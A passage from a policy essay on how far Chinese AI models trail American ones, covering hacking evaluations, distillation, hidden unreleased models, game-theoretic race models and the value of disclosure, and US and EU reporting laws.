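K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If that rate is right and the attempts are independent, someone who ran it ten times would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. A cheap model that usually fails may therefore be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. On tasks that two similar models could both solve every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 cost 28 cents.

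Epoch's researchers tested GLM-5.3 on a more realistic attack. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox before it sends them to users, and the model turned some of these fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Knowing that a closed model could have done this six months earlier would not help defenders much.

A three-month lag in model quality could go with a much larger gap in how much work the models do, because that also depends on computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States could have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened export controls. If two countries had equally good models, the one with eleven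 times the computing power could run about eleven times as many copies.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents the weak hacking results of Moonshot's K3 as support for the charge. That makes some sense, since American models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

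How to interpret the usual estimates depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A company that learns mainly from the answers of American models can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake, and it can copy only models it can reach. In that case, American developers could lengthen the lag by blocking fraudulent accounts or keeping their best models private. Neither step would slow Chinese engineers much if they are making most of the progress themselves. Outsiders cannot settle this from the published weights, because Chinese developers seldom publish their training data.

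### What downloading a model cannot show

Outsiders measure the time between two releases, but governments often want to know who had an ability first. If American developers keep a new ability private for A months and Chinese developers for C months, the real American lead is the measured lag plus A minus C. With a measured lag of three months, the real lead is seven months if American companies wait five months and Chinese companies wait one. If those waits are reversed, China is a month ahead.

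Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu, said that the gap "may in fact be widening" because of unreleased American models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A Chinese developer does not obviously gain from telling customers that its rivals are further ahead than they look, though the head of an American laboratory might have a commercial reason to say so. Tang's claim could, however, help persuade Beijing to provide more chips.

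Chinese companies also withhold models. Anthropic notes that some now seem to keep their best models private, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. A brief from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites reports that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed export controls on both open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If Beijing imposed such controls, outsiders would lose their best evidence about Chinese AI, and the measured lag would grow even if Chinese progress did not slow.

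No one can tell from a model's weights who is using it. Anthropic writes that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Testers can find out how well such a model plans or writes code, but not whether the military has connected it to working weapons.

### Who benefits from which number

In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy. The chairmen wrote that Chinese models no longer "remain safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly hacking. As an example, they cited a September report by an American developer they did not name. It found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. A five-month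 lag is only slightly shorter than six, and a month later Epoch put Zhipu's best model six to seven months behind on hacking overall.

The chairmen also wrote that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers. The report includes a public annex on Zhipu's links to the Chinese military's cyber force, and a classified annex. The classified annex may contain strong evidence about military use or distillation, but most readers cannot tell which of the report's claims, if any, it supports. If the secrecy heuristic applies here, some readers may give the whole report more credit because it has a classified annex.

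Anthropic has a clearer stake, because it competes with cheap Chinese models and wants the government to tighten export controls and act against distillation. It puts American models "at least several months ahead", though it admits that such estimates are uncertain, and thinks the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Almost any gap would fit its argument, since a small one would make the danger urgent and a large one would suggest that the controls are working. The size of the lag is therefore weak evidence for or against its policy. Anthropic may still be right about chips, since Chinese executives also complain of shortages.

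Other sources have an interest in reporting a smaller gap. DeepSeek and Z.ai chose the tests on which they compared themselves with American models. Mozilla promotes open software, and its claim that open models had "caught up on capability and price" is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 4.4 months. CAISI is independent of Chinese developers, but that does not make it neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. But Britain's AISI, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks, which makes that result more credible.

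### A race against someone who is not racing

Haydn Belfield has argued that people who fear a rival's AI should first make sure the rival is racing. Besides the missile gap, his main case is the German atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard were terrified that Hitler would get the bomb first. President Roosevelt approved an American programme in October 1941. In June 1942 German leaders decided against a full effort. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

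The Americans carried on building the bomb. Belfield thinks they may have brought nuclear weapons into the world about a decade early by racing to build them when nobody else was. He fears that the United States could make the same mistake with AI by rushing to build systems at least as capable as people before anyone knows how to make them safe.

One could object that Belfield chose cases that fit his argument. The Soviet bomb project and the missile build-up of the 1960s were real, and American analysts underestimated both. Belfield acknowledges that intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals, so he does not claim that every race is imaginary. His advice to check whether a race is real still holds, because it requires only that some races are imaginary and that joining one is costly.

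The German case is also less damning than it looks in hindsight. Starting the programme was a reasonable precaution, because Germany had not yet decided against a bomb when Roosevelt approved it, and losing such a race would have been disastrous. The better criticism is that the Americans kept going for years without finding out that the danger had passed.

An important difference between Chinese AI and both of Belfield's cases is that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and confirm that a Chinese company is a few months behind the best public American models. Chinese companies are clearly trying to build strong general-purpose AI, but the weights don't show whether the Chinese government is putting national resources into reaching superhuman AI first.

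Some specialists doubt that China's main aim is to catch up at the frontier. In testimony to the House select committee, Kyle Chan described Chinese national programmes, including AI Plus, as geared towards using AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government services. On this view, a model six months behind the frontier may be adequate if factories and hospitals adopt it quickly. Chan also noted that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, so wide adoption is not necessarily peaceful.

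Others emphasise the contest for the lead. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, cites China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 but considers China unlikely to hold a sustained lead by then. Anthropic argues that Beijing is highly motivated to lead and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. It also warns that China could gain an overall advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster, so it does not treat AI Plus as a sign that China has stopped competing for the lead.

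Beijing's treatment of American chips is some evidence that it is not trying to get the best AI model as soon as possible. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China in late 2025, eWeek reported that the Chinese government had urged some companies to pause purchases and use domestic chips instead. A government in a hurry would be unlikely to turn down hardware its developers say they need. But a government planning for a longer competition might accept a few years of slower progress to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off.

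## Whether disclosure would improve forecasts and make a race safer

If American companies published what their unreleased models can do, outsiders would no longer have to guess how far those models are ahead of the public ones. Forecasts of AI progress and estimates of how far China is behind would both improve. But the race wouldn't necessarily be safer. A company that learns it has a comfortable lead may take more time over safety tests, but one that learns a rival is right behind it may skip them.

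### A race in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

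Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, with μ and e both equal to 1. If neither knows even its own ability, both choose the same s. A team that lowers its s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But its AI is also more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2e), which is 0.5 here, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

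If each team learns its own ability, x, but not the other's, a weak team has a reason to cut safety, because it will probably lose otherwise and the danger of its own AI matters only if it wins. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of s = x/2. A team with the maximum ability is as careful as both teams were when they didn't know their own abilities, and any other team takes more risk. The winner's ability is 2/3 on average, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

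If both teams know both abilities, the better team always wins, but the threat of being overtaken limits how safe it can be. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The other team could win by choosing safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader must therefore lower s to Δ/e, where a challenge is no longer worthwhile. With e at 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means an 80 percent chance.

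The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum ability (μ) | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's ability, not even their own. But AI developers can test their own models, so disclosure would move them from the fourth column, where each team knows only its own ability, to the fifth, where everyone's ability is known. At full enmity, this makes the race more dangerous when abilities vary widely. A team that knows only its own ability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both abilities are known, two strong teams also take big risks if their abilities are close.

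Disclosure can help when there is less enmity between teams. If teams know each other's abilities, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety a leader can maintain with a given lead. If teams know only their own ability, the same change raises their safety by only a third.

### Races that luck can decide

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which a higher score only makes winning more likely. A state that leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent if m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

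Revealing both states' abilities makes them compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut safety to get ahead if they are close. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains a state little, so even close rivals stay careful and disclosure makes the race safer on balance. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, disclosure made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. Learning only one's own ability never made the race safer.

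Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness suits the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which research will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They suggest judging a race's decisiveness, m, by how confidently developers predict progress. Between 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American scientists were keeping their work secret. By this test the AI race in 2026 may be fairly decisive, since measured progress has followed a steady trend, but nobody has estimated m for it.

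### Mistaken beliefs and bluffs

In both models, each side knows the range from which its rival's ability is drawn, so its beliefs are right on average and it can't persistently overestimate its rival the way American agencies overestimated Soviet missiles. Another race model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), leaves out uncertainty about who is ahead and by how much, but lists it as a possible extension.

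The older formula gives a rough idea of how a false belief about the lead would affect the risk of disaster. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If it knew its true lead, the chance would be 20 percent.

In the opposite case, the leader is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is 0.8 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. The other team knows the truth and overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.6, which makes the chance of disaster about 40 percent. If the leader learns the truth, the chance rises to 80 percent. Disclosure makes this race safer when it corrects an overestimate of the rival and more dangerous when it corrects an underestimate, and past estimates have been wrong in both directions.

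Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of an overestimate. They argue that the United States took risks because it thought it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing the truth. Their own figures suggest that disclosure would have had a smaller effect. The United States had 40 intercontinental missiles when it discovered the mistake in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965. Some of that growth followed from earlier decisions, but false belief was clearly not the only motive.

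The models also assume that when a state reveals its ability, it tells the truth and its rival believes it at once. In the formula, a bluff like Khrushchev's makes the leading state underestimate its lead and cut safety needlessly. True statements may not help either if the listener has already made up its mind, as the American agencies had about Iraq by March 2003.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

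Rivals might also hold back together, which neither model allows. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. Once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can keep to the pace of safety research as long as it sees the other doing so, and race if the other does not.

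Hidden models weaken this arrangement. If a firm's new models stay secret for a time L, it can race unseen and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low and can sustain restraint when it is high, whatever the value of L. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain restraint only if L is short enough.

Suppose a firm's own full-speed development makes its profits grow at 30 percent a year, while its rival's makes them shrink at 20 percent a year. Both firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of full-speed development. If getting ahead of safety research carries a 5.5 percent yearly risk of disaster, restraint can hold only if firms see each other's new models within about six months. The delay can be as long as a year if the risk is 6 percent, and about three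 years if it is 8 percent. Below 5 percent, restraint cannot hold however quickly firms see each other's models.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, as METR has done, could shorten the lag. The benefit may be larger than their analysis implies, because they assume that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger until its release. Companies use unreleased models in their own work, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so a firm that races in secret may gain from a new model immediately.

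Faster detection can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be reckless and never stop. A firm that will quickly see its rival stop loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. If the firms trust each other moderately, both may wait. Faster detection can then destroy an agreement to stop early, though even faster detection restores it.

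### Existence, strength and method

A developer can disclose that a capability exists, how strong it is, or how it works, and each kind of disclosure has different effects on forecasters and on rivals.

Learning that something is possible can prompt a rival to attempt it. OpenAI reports that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding (2026) cites this example in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* and models a laboratory deciding whether to warn the public about a danger it has found. In the model, a rival can infer from the warning that the laboratory is probably advanced, since advanced projects discover dangerous abilities more often. Laboratories with the most to lose if rivals try to catch up therefore stay silent more often.

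In one numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings. If laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, that share falls to 8 percent, and warnings reduce the risk of an accident more than six times as much. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the model, in which the rival never learns of a confidential warning. In practice, confidential reports can become public, as the companies' report to the government about encryption did.

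Forecasters mostly need to know how strong a capability is. They can use a success rate on a known test in a trend line, but not a bare claim that "AI can attack software." They also need to know how the developer ran the test and, as with the Patriot, what counted as a success. They seldom need to know how the developer achieved the capability. Publishing that would help rivals most, and by closing the gap between them and the developer, it could push both to take more risks.

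| Means | Existence | Strength | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator with confidential access | Can confirm it | Can measure it and publish a figure | Can study it without publishing it |
| Cryptographic commitment | Fixes the date of a claim | Fixes a score, which may still be wrong | Keeps it hidden until the owner reveals it |
| Rival analytical teams | Can challenge the evidence | Can challenge the estimate | Seldom need it |
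| Legal duty to report | Works if the law covers unreleased models | Depends on the tests the law requires | Seldom necessary |
| Monitoring of computing facilities | Can suggest a large training run | Gives only the scale of the effort | Shows almost nothing |

An outside evaluator can publish one figure for the whole industry, which helps forecasters without openly ranking the companies. Companies may still learn about their rivals from it. If there are only two companies and the figure is an average, each can work out the other's score. If the figure is the best score, every company except the leader learns exactly how far behind it is. A range is safer and still precise enough for most forecasts. The evaluator also depends on what companies let it see and publish, as METR found at Anthropic.

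An American evaluator would do little to reassure Beijing. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that when great powers cannot check each other's claims about AI, countries such as Singapore, South Korea and India could certify them. Washington and Beijing might both accept such a country, but they would have to let its experts see their best models, and neither has an obvious reason to agree while it fears theft.

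### Proving a claim later

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments for some of the software flaws that Mythos found. To make one, a company adds a long random number to the text of a claim and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The company publishes only the code. When it later reveals the text and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match. Nobody can recover the text from the code, and the company cannot find a different text that gives the same code. Without the random number, someone who suspected that the text was the name of an encryption algorithm could hash every likely name until one matched.

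Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same for the dates of their encryption findings. Companies could also commit to each internal model's test scores on the day they measure them, and reveal the scores a year later. Forecasters could then measure the release lag and see whether it was growing, and rivals would learn only year-old scores.

A commitment proves when the company wrote something, but the text may be false. A company could also commit to ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so it should have to say how many commitments it has made and open all of them on a fixed date.

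A government that wants better forecasts without publishing anything can have rival analysts assess the same secret evidence. Team B argued only one side, so a fairer test would use two teams, one arguing that an estimate is too high and the other that it is too low.

Monitoring computing facilities needs less cooperation from the company or country concerned. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and power use roughly indicates how many chips are running. But AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Corona's photographs settled the number of Soviet missiles because each launcher meant roughly one missile ready to fire, whereas the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, after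 two years an unchanged data centre could do work that once required one nine times its size. Monitoring is therefore better for detecting an unreported project than for judging how good its model is.

### What the law requires in December 2026

American federal law does not yet require developers to report on unreleased models. A 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs, their safety-test results and their largest computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CAISI's tests were voluntary at first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by late 2026 developers in effect needed the administration's approval to release a frontier model, and that a White House body called the SI Force had given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

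California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can keep these summaries out of public records, so they help officials more than outside forecasters.

Congress has been slower. None of the eleven bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. By early December there were three serious proposals for frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

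| Proposal | Who tests | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or public use | Binding standards, and limits on the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

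The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with unreleased models, because testing would start before a company used a model internally. A licence that applies only at release could give a company with a worrying model another reason to keep it in-house. The limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure intelligence.

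The SAFE AI Act's three House sponsors released an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy is the bill's only Republican backer. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would take 18 months to begin. If time horizons kept growing tenfold a year, models could by then handle tasks about 30 times as long.

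The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, even if training hasn't ended. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company never sells.

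European officials also face limits on what they can ask for. Tran notes that the Act restricts disclosure to what is "strictly necessary" but does not define the phrase, and argues that companies can delay enforcement by claiming trade secrecy.

Acharya and Delaney want the American government to require companies to report on their internal models, including how they use and protect them. The security part matters because a report to officials that a company has an exceptional model would also be valuable to a thief. They also suggest using the time before release to let defenders prepare, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Officials can do that only if someone tells them about the model before its release.

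### Deterring a project that nobody can see

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it, if necessary by destroying data centres. A state could carry out that threat in time only if it knew where the project was and how far it had got. Satellites may find the data centre, but the decisive advance could be a better training method running on existing chips, in a model that only a few hundred employees had seen.

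Errors would also be more dangerous than in an ordinary race. The United States wasted money when it overestimated Soviet missiles, but a country that overestimates a rival's AI could launch an attack. Suppose an intelligence agency checks every three months whether a rival has crossed the line, and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

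Openness could reduce false alarms, but it could also reveal a real reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would ordinarily go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's research, but they think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Hiding such progress might therefore protect the country making it, at least for a while.

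An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence would break down altogether because the loser of such a race could never recover. Each side would then have an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other did. This argument assumes that being first brings almost total power and that both governments believe it does. If they expect a smaller or more temporary advantage, they have less reason to take that risk.

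### Why states keep quiet

A government can know how strong a rival is without knowing how the rival intends to use that strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that would not use powerful AI to override another country's sovereignty but has to convince that country of this. Proof that the leader has a decisive advantage would make its good intentions matter more. To reassure the other country, the leader would need to make a sacrifice that a state planning to dominate would avoid.

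A weak state has reasons to hide the truth. If Khrushchev had opened his missile bases in 1960, he might have calmed the Americans, but he would also have shown them where to strike and that he had almost nothing to retaliate with. Research cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues finds that states may keep their capabilities private to get better terms in negotiations, even when this makes war more likely.

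Secrecy sometimes prevents a race. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and its rivals did not start programmes in response. Other governments want their strength known. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 were partly meant to deter rivals.

Whether a government reveals a capability depends on whether a rival could counter it. A hydrogen bomb still works after the enemy learns of it, but a way to read an enemy's messages stops working once the enemy changes its encryption. Governments are therefore more likely to announce AI capabilities that deter rivals than ones rivals could counter. Forecasters who rely on official announcements will underestimate the capabilities that rivals could counter, and a law that makes companies report to the government won't correct this if the government keeps the reports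 secret.
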